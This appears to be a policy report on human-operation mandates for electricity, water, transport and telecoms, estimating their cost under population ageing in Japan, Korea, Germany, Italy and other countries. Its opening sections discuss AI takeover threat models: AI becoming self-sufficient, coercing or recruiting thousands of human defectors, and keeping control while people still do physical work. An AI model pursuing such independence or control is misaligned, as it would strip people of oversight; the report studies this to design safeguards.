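# Ranking countries by the cost of requiring human operators in critical infrastructure

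## Why keep people running critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the electricity, water, transport and telecommunications systems that a society cannot do without for long. Machines do much of the work in all four, and people do the rest, such as mending power lines, replacing pumps, driving lorries and splicing cables. A human-operation mandate is a legal rule that people, not machines, must carry out specified tasks at a chokepoint. A chokepoint is a physical post or facility whose loss would stop a much larger system, such as a substation that feeds a whole city.

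The argument for requiring human operators comes from people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system runs on chips, the chips need electricity, and power stations wear out. As long as people still do some of the repairs, mining or chip-making, an AI system that got rid of them would eventually stop running. This dependence would give people some protection even from an AI system whose goals conflicted with theirs.

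Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would probably treat people kindly, because the machines could not exist without them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, families of AI systems compete to spread, and people restart them after failures. As long as no AI family can restart itself, a shrinking human population weakens AI too, and AI cannot drive human numbers to zero. This protection ends once AI no longer depends on people, and even while it lasts, people in the model may survive without doing well.

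Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the matter as a bargain. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI system could still produce without human help, and γ the fraction it would lose if people fought back. Let x be the share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. An AI system that cares nothing for people will accept leaving them that share only if

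x < 1 − θ + γ.

If people need a tenth of the resources and can do no damage, the bargain is possible only while θ stays below 0.9. Mohseni assumes, without proof, that θ rises and γ falls as AI improves. A law requiring human operators is an attempt to keep θ low once technology would let it rise. According to Mohseni, this would only provide more time, in which researchers could learn to build AI systems that share human goals.

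### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes the far end of that scale in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Cotra asks when a population of AI systems, together with its chips, power plants, factories and robots, could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to keep repairing buildings and power lines. To keep growing once better software yielded no more gains, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* adds machine tools to the list, along with roads and bridges for transport.

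The case for a mandate depends on the fact that ability alone would not make AI self-sufficient. In one of Cotra's examples, AI systems could run power plants through robots, but people still build and maintain the plants. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not get robots to the grid in time, though Cotra allows that they might find some creative way out. She doubts this situation would last, because companies would race to automate as soon as they could. She guesses that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, partly because the industry is lightly regulated. Electricity and water are more heavily regulated, so her guess is more likely to hold for a chip company than for a grid operator.

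Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks self-sufficient AI is much further off than Cotra does. In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to arrive within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee argues mostly from robots he has watched. Six years before the debate, he saw a small wheeled delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects humanoid robots to be similarly slow, taking 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the hundred million or more cheap, repairable machines that could replace people. Hands are hard to build, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week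 is not worth buying, however clever its software. Lee also doubts that all the necessary knowledge is written down. He thinks that if every worker in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that firms already make humanoid robots by the thousand, and she suspects that these are of little use today mainly because their software is poor. She argues that chip makers have good reason to train AI on their unwritten knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI system could start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also leaves open the possibility that tiny self-copying machines, closer to bacteria than to robots, could make robots unnecessary. Her reply addresses skill better than durability. She does not show that robots will soon last as long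 between repairs as human bodies do, and Lee's scepticism rests largely on this point. The two agree on much of the evidence that would settle their disagreement: better robot hands and a steep rise in the number of humanoid robots built.

The gap between the two forecasts matters a good deal for a law meant to hold in the 2040s. If Cotra is right, machines able to do the whole job will probably exist by 2036, and in the following decade the law may be the only thing keeping people in these jobs. If Lee is right, specialised machines will have taken over 95 to 99% of many jobs, and people will do the rest whether or not a law requires it.

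### How many people, and under whose control

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need on the way to self-sufficiency. Cotra asks whether a thousand might be enough, or if not, then thousands, working alongside millions of robots. These people would need no training, because they would wear cameras and earpieces and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee first says tens of millions, and when pressed he will not choose between millions and hundreds of millions. He thinks so many would be needed because people have to be where the work is. Somebody has to climb the telephone poles and crawl under the floors, and if a machine in a Chilean mine needs human help one time in a hundred, somebody has to be in Chile to provide it.

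Nobody has counted the people that today's AI systems depend on. Cotra guesses there are tens of millions, and she would like somebody to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls. The number matters to her because an AI system could coerce a few thousand people, or recruit that many willing defectors. A law that kept ten thousand people at work would also give little protection against an AI system that could find ten thousand others to do as it told them. Tens of millions of workers spread over the world would be far harder to replace or frighten.

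Even then, a human-operation mandate makes people harder to dispense with but does not protect them from losing control to AI systems. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and stay firmly in control, while people still did key physical tasks for them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who puts an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. In the years between, people could be repairing power lines for an AI system they no longer governed. In Mohseni's model, an AI system with overwhelming bargaining power gives people just enough to keep them working, which can be less than they had before.

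Lee would object that this gives the AI system too much credit. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that a rogue system would start at a massive material disadvantage to governments and large companies, which hold the physical resources and will not want to give them up. This is reassuring only if they keep control of those resources, and requiring human operators is one way to ensure that they do.

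### What counts as a human-operation mandate

Most existing rules on AI in infrastructure concern human oversight rather than human operation. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the European Union's AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, but requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The paper sorts the possible arrangements into four modes. In the first, the machine runs alone within fixed safety limits. In the second, a person watches and can interrupt. In the third, a person must approve each important action. In the fourth, people set the goals and limits and leave the rest to the machine.

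All four modes describe who makes decisions but leave open who does the physical work. Robots could carry out every repair even if an engineer had to approve each one. If the engineer disappeared, only a software check would stop the robots from starting the next job. A human-operation mandate requires people to do the work themselves.

A plan for going back to manual control is little help if nobody practises it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch a system off and physical access to the switch, yet be unable to act because it has no workable alternative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains that this comes about as infrastructure becomes so entangled with AI that removing the AI would risk collapse, while people lose the skills they would need to take over. Staff who do a job every day keep those skills without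 drills.

A rough test of whether a rule mandates human operation is to imagine that the people stop coming to work. If the facility would keep running as before, the rule is weaker than a human-operation mandate.

Suppose one person in a control room watches forty unstaffed substations on a screen, while automatic equipment does the switching and robots do the inspections and repairs. This is remote supervision, and it fails the test because the power would stay on without that person. If the law reserves repairs for human crews, who drive out when something breaks, the substations are under a mandate for repair but not for operation. This is why the definition refers to specified tasks. A reader commenting on Understanding AI suggested an intermediate rule under which only an operator on the site could control the repair robots, with up to ten robots per operator. This rule would keep a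 person at the site but leave the physical work to the robots, so it counts as close supervision under the definition used here.

In the second case, crews turn the valves and replace the transformers, while an AI system tells them through earpieces which ones and when. This meets the definition of human operation because the work stops if the crew walks out, but it is the weakest form that does. Without the AI's instructions, the crew may have no idea how to run the plant, and since the job takes no training, almost anyone could replace them. The case is plausible. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a period of AI-directed human labour, with workers wearing cameras and microphones, before fully automatic factories, because it needs better software but no new robots. They guess, very roughly, that it could raise physical output about tenfold. Employers would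 therefore have strong reason to adopt it, and a government that wanted crews who could do more than follow instructions would have to require by law that they know the work and regularly do it without AI direction.

### Why countries need comparing

Another reader in the same comment thread at Understanding AI proposed banning dexterous robots, so that computers would "still need us to maintain them". This reader thought the on-site-operator rule too weak, arguing that any such rule would have to be enforceable globally, against strong economic incentives to break it, and that human-level dexterity in a robot is easier to detect than a wireless link to the internet. Whether a rule has to hold everywhere depends on where an AI system could build what it needs.

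If an AI system could build anywhere with a decent industrial base, the least reliable country would matter most, because the system needs only one place where machines may do everything. As an invented example, if nine countries each have an independent 95% chance of keeping the rule until 2050, the chance that all nine keep it is 63%. If one country's chance drops to 50%, the chance for all nine falls to 33%, and raising one of the other eight to 99% increases it only to 35%. Even if the countries' chances are linked, the chance that all nine keep the rule can't exceed the weakest country's chance.

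A country could start with relatively few robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with abundant AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year. At that pace, ten thousand robots would become about ten million in a decade, if there were enough materials. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in such a build-up, so the country that drops the human-operator rule could also be one that builds robots quickly.

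Mohseni reaches a related result by analyzing bargaining. If an AI system can get the same input from several identical groups of people, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had with no bargain, however much the AI system needs the input. Groups can avoid this by controlling the input jointly, which for countries would mean a treaty.

If the supply chain instead has to pass through one particular country, that country's rule may be enough, whatever the others do. Chips are the obvious candidate. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the most capable AI systems rely on chips from one dominant provider, which relies on one dominant manufacturer. Cotra names the Taiwanese company TSMC as the bottleneck in making them. Requiring human operators in Taiwan's chip plants, or in the grid that powers them, might do more than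 the same law in a dozen other places. It would not switch off the chips already in use, however, and Taiwan's position may not last, because companies want more factories in more countries and AI that needed less computing power would also reduce dependence on them. Mohseni warns that whoever controls the chokepoint has the political leverage, and everyone else has to hope for good treatment.

If people are still needed in every distant mine, as Lee envisions, some countries are more likely to be indispensable. If Cotra's general-purpose robots could find new sources when old ones closed, the least reliable country matters more. Nobody can yet say which picture will fit the 2040s, so we need to know where a rule requiring human operators would be most likely to fail. Ageing makes the problem worse, because a country short of workers pays more for every job it closes to machines and has more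 to gain by abandoning the rule. To identify the states that could least credibly keep such a rule between 2040 and 2050, this report mainly compares South Korea, Japan, China, Germany and Italy, with Spain, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States for contrast.

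## What a human-operation mandate would cost

A law that reserves jobs for people costs nothing as long as people are the cheapest way to do them, because employers would hire them anyway. It starts to cost money once a machine can do the same work for less. The yearly cost, as a share of the economy, is then

cost = (N × G + U × L) ÷ GDP.

N is the number of filled mandated posts, counted as full-time jobs. G, the cost gap, is the yearly cost of a human in a post minus the yearly cost of a machine doing the same work. U is the number of empty mandated posts. L is the yearly loss from each empty post, minus what the machine would have cost. Dividing by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, makes large and small countries comparable.

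The human side of the cost gap, G, includes pay, the employer's social contributions and training. The machine side includes the purchase price spread over the machine's working life, plus electricity, software and repairs. Where the machine costs more than the person, G is set to zero. A mandate might therefore cost very little in the 2040s if Lee's forecast is right, but the gap could be wide by then if Cotra's forecast is right.

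Operators' pay only approximates what their labor costs the country. When a water company pays an operator $80,000, the money moves from the company's customers to the operator, so the payment itself doesn't make the country poorer. The country loses whatever the operator would have produced in another job, which economists call the opportunity cost. The two amounts are often close, because a company has to offer roughly what other employers would pay. They differ more when an industry pays unusually well, or when the operator would otherwise have been out of work.

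In Korea, pay may overstate what the country loses by employing an operator in electricity and gas, but it is probably a fair guide in water and waste. According to the Korea Labor Institute's *주요 노동동향* (2026), a monthly digest of labour statistics, employees in electricity and gas earned an average of 7.87 million won a month in 2025, compared with 4.21 million across all industries. An electricity worker therefore costs about 94 million won a year. If that worker could earn as much in a bank, the country also loses about 94 million. If the next best job pays the national average, the country loses only about 50 million, and electricity customers pay the other 44 million as a premium. In water and waste, monthly pay is 4.53 million won, slightly above average, but staff work 169 hours a month against a national average of 154. They earn a little less per hour than other Koreans, so their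 pay is probably close to the value of what they would produce elsewhere.

### A worked example

A hypothetical country has 30 million workers, a GDP of $2 trillion and 300,000 mandated posts, all filled. A human in one of these posts costs $80,000 a year, and a machine would cost $30,000. The cost gap is $50,000 per post, so the mandate costs $15 billion a year, or 0.75% of GDP.

If the country ages and loses a quarter of its workers while GDP and the number of posts stay the same, the posts take up 1.33% of the workforce instead of 1%. Because workers are scarcer, the cost of a human operator rises to $96,000. The cost gap is then $66,000, so the mandate costs $19.8 billion, or 0.99% of GDP.

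The extra $4.8 billion comes entirely from the higher cost of each operator, not directly from the smaller workforce. A country could lose a quarter of its workers and pay no more for its mandate if wages stayed flat and every post stayed filled. Ageing matters only to the extent that it raises the cost of employing people, leaves posts empty or shrinks the economy.

If GDP stays fixed with a quarter fewer workers, each remaining worker produces a third more, while the cost of a human rises by only a fifth. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) makes a similar assumption in its *事務局説明資料* (2025), a set of slides for an advisory panel. In the slides' growth scenario for 2040, output per worker rises by 2.3% a year after inflation and wages by 1.3%, which adds up to about 54% more output per worker and 28% more pay between 2021 and 2040. The table shows results for the invented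 country under other assumptions.

| Case | Human cost | Machine cost | GDP | Cost of mandate | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $80,000 | $30,000 | $2.0tn | $15.0bn | 0.75% |
| A quarter fewer workers | $96,000 | $30,000 | $2.0tn | $19.8bn | 0.99% |
| The same, but pay keeps up with output per worker | $106,667 | $30,000 | $2.0tn | $23.0bn | 1.15% |
| A quarter fewer workers and a quarter less GDP | $96,000 | $30,000 | $1.5tn | $19.8bn | 1.32% |
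| No ageing, cheaper machines | $80,000 | $10,000 | $2.0tn | $21.0bn | 1.05% |
| No ageing, cheaper machines, lower pay | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2.0tn | $12.0bn | 0.60% |

### Cheaper machines and lower wages

The mandate can also become more expensive in a young country, so age structure alone is not enough to predict its cost. If the machine's yearly cost falls from $30,000 to $10,000 and nothing else changes, the mandate costs $21 billion, more than it costs after the loss of a quarter of the workforce.

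The effect is limited, however, because a machine's cost can't fall below zero. The cost gap therefore can't exceed the full cost of the human, which in the starting case would make the bill $24 billion, or 1.2% of GDP. Robots are also traded goods, so their price will probably differ less between Korea and Poland than wages do. Once machines are cheap everywhere, differences in G between countries will come mostly from the cost of human operators.

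The same machines could also make human operators cost less. If robots take over much of the other work an operator might have done, the operator's alternatives get worse and the opportunity cost falls. The gap between human and machine costs stays the same only if pay falls by as many dollars as the machine's cost does, so it takes a 25% pay cut to offset a $20,000 drop in the machine's cost. In the last row of the table, pay falls further than that, and the mandate costs less than it did at the start.

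Utilities might not see this saving in their accounts. If unions or pay scales hold operators' wages at $80,000 while their best alternative job now pays $50,000, the mandate still costs the companies $70,000 per post, although it costs the country only $40,000. A government under pressure from electricity companies could then abandon a mandate that had become cheaper for the country.

### Why the posts outlast the population

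The example kept the number of posts fixed while the workforce shrank, which is roughly what one would expect for pipes and power lines. Suppose a 20-kilometre water main serves 1,000 households. If a quarter of the households leave, scattered along the route, the company still has to maintain all 20 kilometres because somebody still lives at the far end. There are now about 27 metres of pipe per household instead of 20. The pipe corrodes at much the same rate regardless of how many people use it, and the crew has just as far to drive.

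The company can close a branch only when the last customer on it has left or agreed to move. Staffing at a chokepoint is similarly hard to cut, because a substation that feeds a city of a million needs about the same crew when the city shrinks to 750,000.

METI's *エッセンシャルサービス産業政策* (2025), an interim report on essential services, describes the same cost pressure in shops, taxis and other local services. It warns that costs rise as customers become more thinly spread. It also says that rural services need not match those in big cities, and that providers can adapt them to local demand. Bus services are much easier to adapt in this way than water mains. In the Edamitsu district of Kitakyushu, in southern Japan, bus companies cut routes as the population fell, and shared taxis now link the hilly streets to the remaining buses.

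The assumption that the number of operator posts stays fixed suits electricity and water better than transport, where operators can run fewer services. It also becomes less reliable over time, since a government could close whole settlements, moving the residents out and removing the pipes.

### How many people work in infrastructure

Japan's official figures show how much the number of jobs in the affected industries depends on which industries a mandate covers. *産業別就業者数*, a chart of employment by industry from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), puts total employment in 2025 at 68.28 million. Electricity, gas, heat and water together employed 330,000 people, or 0.5% of the total. Transport and post employed 3.45 million, or 5.1%. Information and communications employed 3.02 million, or 4.4%, but this group is much wider than telecommunications and includes software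 firms. Together, the three groups account for 10% of all jobs.

Only some of these jobs would fall under a mandate. A power company also employs accountants and sales staff, and a law about chokepoints would have no reason to cover a parcel courier. JILPT's *職業別就業者数*, which counts by occupation instead, lists 2.14 million people who drive vehicles or operate machinery, or 3.1% of workers across all industries. The industry figures also leave out some relevant people. Statisticians may classify a contractor who replaces water mains as a construction worker, and construction employs another 7% of Japanese workers. Neither count gives the number of mandated posts, which would have to come from a list of sites and tasks.

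Korean statistics group water with sewage and waste, and electricity with gas, so Japan's 0.5% has no exact Korean counterpart. Without comparable shares for Korea, China, Germany and Italy, the Japanese figures can give only an order of magnitude for those countries. Korea is, however, close in size to the hypothetical country. Its average employment in 2025 was 28.77 million, according to official data reported in Asia Business Daily's *193,000 More Employed Last Year* (2026), so a mandate covering 1% of jobs would cover about 288,000 people.

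In Japan, whether lorry drivers count as operators of critical infrastructure would affect the cost of a mandate more than any plausible error in the wage figures. On a rough calculation that uses an illustrative cost gap of 5 million yen per job, a law covering every job in electricity, gas, heat and water would cost 1.65 trillion yen a year, or about 0.3% of Japan's GDP of roughly 559 trillion. Adding every job in transport and post would raise the cost to 18.9 trillion yen, or 3.4%.

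### Whether so few posts can matter

An obvious objection is that a rich country can surely find enough workers, however much its population ages, if a mandate takes up only half a percent of the workforce, or even 1%. Employers in every country already absorb larger changes when one industry declines and another grows.

The objection is largely right about the national total. A mandate confined to electricity and water would not by itself exhaust any country's supply of workers. But an employer filling a post needs a particular kind of person in a particular place, and national totals are a poor guide to whether one is available. High-voltage work requires a licence and years of practice. Control rooms need staff at night, and dams and substations are often far from where people want to live.

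A balanced job market overall can hide shortages in particular occupations. METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026) projects that employment in Japan will fall from about 67 million in 2022 to 63 million in 2040, with no large shortage overall. But it also projects a possible surplus of 4.4 million clerical workers alongside a shortage of 2.6 million workers in hands-on jobs such as production, construction and services. Recruit Works Institute (2023), a Japanese research body, expects a much worse overall shortage, also concentrated in certain occupations. It forecast that in 2040 Japan would lack 24% of the drivers and 22% of the construction workers it needed.

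The surplus clerks could fill mandated posts at a low opportunity cost, but they would have to agree to retrain for outdoor or night work and to move house. METI's forecast balances partly because AI and robots reduce the need for labour. A human-operation mandate would prevent that reduction in the posts it covers, so those posts could stay short of people while the rest of the economy adjusted.

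Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes 4.7 people, because a month has about 730 hours and Korean employees in electricity and gas work 155.5 of them on average. If safety rules require two people on site, it takes more than nine. If a remote station has one such position and five qualified operators, a single resignation leaves it 20% short. The other four would each have to work about 183 hours a month, 27 more than the industry average, until a replacement qualified. Unemployed clerks in the capital could not fill the vacancy, because they would lack the qualification and live too far away.

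A defender of the objection could reasonably answer that employers should pay more. In the invented country, doubling the $80,000 spent on each of the 30,000 hardest posts to fill would add $2.4 billion, or 0.12% of GDP, which is affordable because the posts are few. But higher pay cannot produce a licensed operator next month, and some of the operators it attracts will come from other stations. A narrow mandate is therefore likely to cause years of thin staffing at scattered sites, at a modest cost to the country as a whole. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage an empty post does.

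### What an empty post costs

The loss from empty posts is the least certain part of the formula, and it can outweigh everything else. If one in twenty mandated posts is empty in the invented country after its population has aged, the 285,000 filled posts cost $18.8 billion and 15,000 are empty. Two invented figures for the annual loss per empty post show how much the total can vary. At $400,000, the total is $24.8 billion a year, or 1.24% of GDP. At $2 million, which assumes that some of the empty posts are at chokepoints, it nearly doubles to $48.8 billion, or 2.44%.

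In November 2025, Jiji Press' *Service Shortages to Dent Japan FY '40 GDP by 76 T. Yen* (2025) reported a METI projection that Japan's GDP in fiscal 2040 could be 76 trillion yen lower than planned if essential services remained inadequate. That is about a tenth of the GDP METI hopes for, but it is not an estimate of what leaving infrastructure posts empty would cost.

The slides METI showed its panel two days later set out the calculation. It starts from the growth scenario, in which strong industrial policy and heavy investment raise inflation-adjusted GDP from 547 trillion yen in 2021 to 750 trillion in 2040. In that scenario, the essential services grow from about 104 trillion yen to about 120 trillion. METI then assumes that without new policy they would not grow at all. The difference of 16 trillion yen is the direct loss, which METI gives as about 14% of the 120 trillion.

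METI gets the other 60 trillion yen, nearly four-fifths of the headline figure, by assuming that all other industries lose the same 14%. It reasons that residents will leave a district without shops, buses or doctors, that local factories will then lose their workers, and that a shortage of lorry drivers will hurt every industry, but it does not measure these effects. It applies the 14% to the 441 trillion yen these industries produced in 2021. Using the 630 trillion they would produce in the 2040 scenario would have given about 88 trillion.

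Of the services METI counts, only road transport is critical infrastructure as defined here. The rest are retail, car repair, health care, social welfare, care for the elderly, and personal services such as laundries and hairdressers. Electricity, water, railways and telecommunications are among the "other industries" that incur the indirect loss. METI focuses on privately provided services, on the grounds that the state already takes the necessary steps to keep public ones such as water running.

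METI also cautions in the interim report that the 76 trillion yen is forgone growth and would not shrink today's economy. Even with the full loss, GDP in 2040 would be 674 trillion yen, about 23% above its 2021 level.

The estimate supports the idea that missing services can do damage well beyond their own industry, and METI's account of how this happens is plausible. But the estimate gives no value for L. METI calculated the 76 trillion from the gap between two growth paths and never counted the workers whose absence would cause the loss, so the total can't be divided by the number of empty posts.

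Average output per worker, about 8.2 million yen a year in Japan, is a more modest starting point for estimating the loss from an unfilled post. The true loss may be lower for an ordinary post, such as one on a large repair crew, because colleagues can cover some of the work. At a substation that feeds a whole city, the loss could be many times higher, or it could be zero for years until something breaks and nobody is there to fix it.

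## How old each country will be by 2050

Nobody can yet observe how ageing will affect operators' pay or vacancies in 2045, but demographers can project a country's age structure fairly well. They usually summarise it with the old-age ratio, which is the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 people aged 20 to 64.

Many statisticians start the working ages at 15 instead of 20. This lowers the ratio because it counts teenagers as potential workers, although most of them are at school. *Population structure and ageing*, by the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, uses the 15–64 band and gives Italy a ratio of 38.4 in January 2024. *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses the 20–64 band and gives Italy 42.0 for the same year.

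Mixing the two age bands can reverse a comparison. *Old Age Dependency* (Fleck, 2026) reports United Nations (UN) projections for 2050 of 75.6 for Korea and 70.4 for Italy, both on the 15–64 band, which make Korea the older country. Comparing Korea's 75.6 with the OECD's 76.6 for Italy in 2054 would make Korea look younger. *Korea faces disaster unless rapid population aging is properly addressed* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the US Census Bureau's ratio for Korea in 2025 as 29.5, which is close to the OECD's 29.3 for 2024 only by coincidence. The Bureau's figures imply that 69% of Koreans are of working age, which fits the wider 15–64 band.

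The table gives the OECD's ratios, which use the 20–64 age band. They come from the middle projection in the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the UN Population Division still presents as its current edition.

| Country | 2024 | 2054 | Year it reaches Japan's 2023 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 29.3 | 84.5 | 2038 |
| Japan | 54.9 | 80.0 | 2023 |
| Italy | 42.0 | 76.6 | 2034 |
| Spain | 34.9 | 76.2 | 2039 |
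| Poland | 33.7 | 67.8 | – |
| China | 23.1 | 64.2 | 2050 |
| Germany | 39.8 | 59.7 | 2036 |
| United Kingdom | 34.0 | 46.1 | 2077 |
| United States | 30.8 | 42.9 | 2099 |

The dates in the last column come from *Aging, Population Projections, and Public Pensions* (İmrohoroğlu, 2025), which leaves out Poland. The study uses the same UN projections but gets somewhat lower ratios (52.2 for Japan in 2023) than the OECD, so its dates are a better guide to the order of the countries than to their exact levels.

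### The order in the 2040s

Korea ranks first in the table only because the figures are for 2054, just after the period of interest. İmrohoroğlu expects Korea to overtake Japan in 2050, so Japan would be the oldest of the nine for nearly all of the 2040s. An earlier OECD edition, based on an older UN revision, projected 80.7 for Japan and 78.8 for Korea in 2050.

The 2054 figure is even more misleading for China, which will not reach Japan's 2023 level until 2050 and will still be much younger than that in 2040. *The growing burden of old age dependency* (News Anarchist, 2026) gives China a ratio of 52.3 for 2050, with working age defined as 15–64. The site is not reliable, though its figures for Korea and Italy match Fleck's.

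Germany ages early and then almost stops. It passes Japan's 2023 level in 2036, and the OECD projects 59.7 for 2054 and 58.8 for 2084. Italy, Korea and Spain will also have passed Japan's 2023 level by 2040. Korea's own 2022 projection, reported in Asia Business Daily's *South Korea in 20 Years*, puts the country at 63.4 in 2040, counting ages 15–64 as working age. Japan would drop to sixth place if the increase since 2024 mattered more than the level, so the ranking method has to specify which counts for more.

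### Older people, workers and operators

A country's old-age ratio can rise while its working-age population grows. The OECD expects Australia to have 20% more people aged 20 to 64 in 2064 than in 2024, yet Australia's ratio rises from 30.4 to 45.2 by 2054 because the number of older people grows faster.

Asia Business Daily reported in 2023 that Korea's working-age population would also fall, from about 36 million to 24 million by 2050, while the number of people aged 65 and over would rise from 9.5 million to 18 million. That would raise the number of older people per 100 of working age from 26 to 75. The growth in older people alone would raise it to 50, and the loss of working-age people alone would raise it to 40. For an electricity company trying to hire, the more immediate problem would be the loss of a third of the working-age population.

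Ranking countries by the share of working-age people they are projected to lose gives a different order. Poland's ratio in 2054 is 12 points below Japan's, but the OECD expects the number of people aged 20 to 64 to fall by over 35% in Poland, Italy and Korea between 2024 and 2064, and by over 30% in Japan and Spain. The Digital Agency of Japan's *Priority Plan for the Advancement of a Digital Society* (2025) quotes Japan's official projection that the number of people aged 15 to 64 will fall from 73.73 million in 2024 to 55.4 million in 2050, a loss of a quarter, or about 700,000 people a year.

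The ratio also doesn't account for who has a job. If Japan's decline is steady, about 62 million people will be between 15 and 64 in 2040, fewer than the 63 million METI expects to be at work. Some of those 62 million will be students or parents at home, so METI's forecast depends on many people working past 65.

A national old-age ratio is an especially poor guide to the age of the people who run the infrastructure. Suppose an electricity company has 4,500 staff who all retire at 65. If their ages are spread evenly from 20 to 64, about 100 retire each year. If the company hired few people for decades and everyone is now between 50 and 64, about 300 retire each year, regardless of how old the country's population is. A ranking of countries by the risk of losing operators would ideally use the ages of line crews and water engineers instead.

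The ratio also varies within countries. *An ageing Europe*, from data.europa.eu, maps it by district and finds the highest values mostly in rural areas, including parts of eastern Germany. Some of these areas already have around 70 older people per 100 of working age, compared with 17.8 in Copenhagen. Remote dams and substations are hard to staff anyway, and some in Germany may already be in districts with a higher ratio than the country as a whole is expected to reach this century.

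### How ageing makes operators more expensive

The most direct effect is a shortage of recruits. According to Asia Business Daily's figures, Korea has 5.8 million children under 15, or about 390,000 for each year of age, and 36 million people of working age, or about 720,000 for each year of age. The children will reach working age by the early 2040s, and their average year group is only 54% as large as that of the current working-age population.

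If the company with 100 retirements a year keeps attracting the same share of each year group, it will hire about 54 replacements. It has to recruit the other 46 from other employers, who are also short of recruits, and it will usually have to pay more. With machines ruled out, the alternatives are to leave posts empty or hire from abroad.

Older people also need care, and so far people provide most of it. The Census Bureau projects that the share of Koreans aged 80 and over will rise from 4.8% to 18.3% by 2060, according to the Korea Times. If every ten people over 80 needed one full-time care worker, their care would take 0.7% of Korea's working-age population now and 3.6% in 2060. That increase is nearly three times the size of a mandate covering 1% of jobs. In the European Union, Bruegel (2025), a Brussels research institute, expects the share of people aged 85 and over to more than double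 by 2050, while the working-age population falls in 22 of the 27 member countries.

Utilities and care homes compete mostly for school-leavers and people changing careers, since few qualified electricians will leave the grid to work in a nursing home. A government that pays for care may have to raise care workers' wages just as utilities need to recruit. Robots that could help with lifting and washing would reduce this competition.

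### Japan as a test

Japan provides good evidence that an older country does not necessarily have expensive labour. Its old-age ratio rose from 22.6 in 1994 to 54.9 in 2024, yet average pay after inflation hardly grew. Weak growth held wages down, and many more women and older people took jobs, so the number of workers held up much better than the number of people aged 20 to 64.

Japan has few people left to bring into work, though. In 2025 it had 68 million people in work, some of them over 65, and fewer than 74 million people aged 15 to 64. The Digital Agency already reports that the number of field workers in water and sewerage is shrinking, while facilities age and revenue falls. It warns of growing concern that even minimum essential public services may become hard to maintain. At a ratio of 55, Japan's services are therefore strained but still running.

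Japan, the oldest of the nine countries, is already relaxing some rules that keep people on site, and its government presents digital technology as a remedy for the labour shortage. According to the agency, by the end of May 2025 Japan had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 legal provisions that stood in the way of digital technology, including rules on visual inspection.

Germany will be as old as Japan is now in about ten years and will then level off only slightly older, so Japan's experience is a fair guide to Germany's future. Japan has coped, which suggests that age structure alone would not force Germany to give up human operators in the 2040s. Japan's past is a much weaker guide for Korea, Italy, Spain and Japan itself, because they are all heading for ratios above 75, which no large country has experienced.

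### Working longer

A later retirement age would turn some of the people counted as old in the ratio into workers. İmrohoroğlu calculates how far the full pension age would have to rise, by one year every five years from 2029, to return the balance between people above and below it to its 2023 level by 2100. Japan's pension age would have to rise from 65 to between 71 and 72. The age would have to reach 75 in Germany, 78 in Italy and Spain, 85 in Korea and over 83 in China, where the calculation starts from 60. Japan needs the smallest change because most of its ageing has already happened. İmrohoroğlu does not expect any country to do this, and on that timetable pension ages would rise by only five years by 2050.

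Raising the pension age does not ensure that people keep working until they reach it. Employment among people over 55 has risen over the past two decades, but the OECD (2025) finds that it drops quickly from age 60 and that many people stop working well before they can claim a pension. Poor health is one obstacle for workers who climb poles or lift valves. In 2018, around 60% of people in their sixties in the United States and China reported mobility problems, compared with under 30% in Switzerland, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *By 2060, U.S. Population Will Be Younger Than Almost Half the World's*.

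Healthy life expectancy also differs within Europe. The Vienna Institute of Demography's *Demographic divides* (2026) puts the number of years a newborn boy can expect to live without long-standing limits on everyday activities at 62.1 in Germany and 68.5 in Italy. These figures depend on how people describe their own health, and Germans and Italians may answer the same question differently. If the difference is real, it would be easier for Italian repair crews to work two extra years than for German ones. Longer careers are more promising in control rooms in both countries, since an experienced operator of 68 can still monitor screens as long as the night shifts are bearable.

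### How wrong the projections could be

Projections for the 2040s are more reliable than most forecasts that far ahead because everyone who will be aged 20 to 64 at the end of 2045 is already alive. Babies born from 2027 onwards can affect the 2050 ratio only by adding 20- to 23-year-olds. Germany's retirements will come sooner, with about one in four Germans aged 67 or older by 2035 under every variant of the country's official projection, Firstpost reports.

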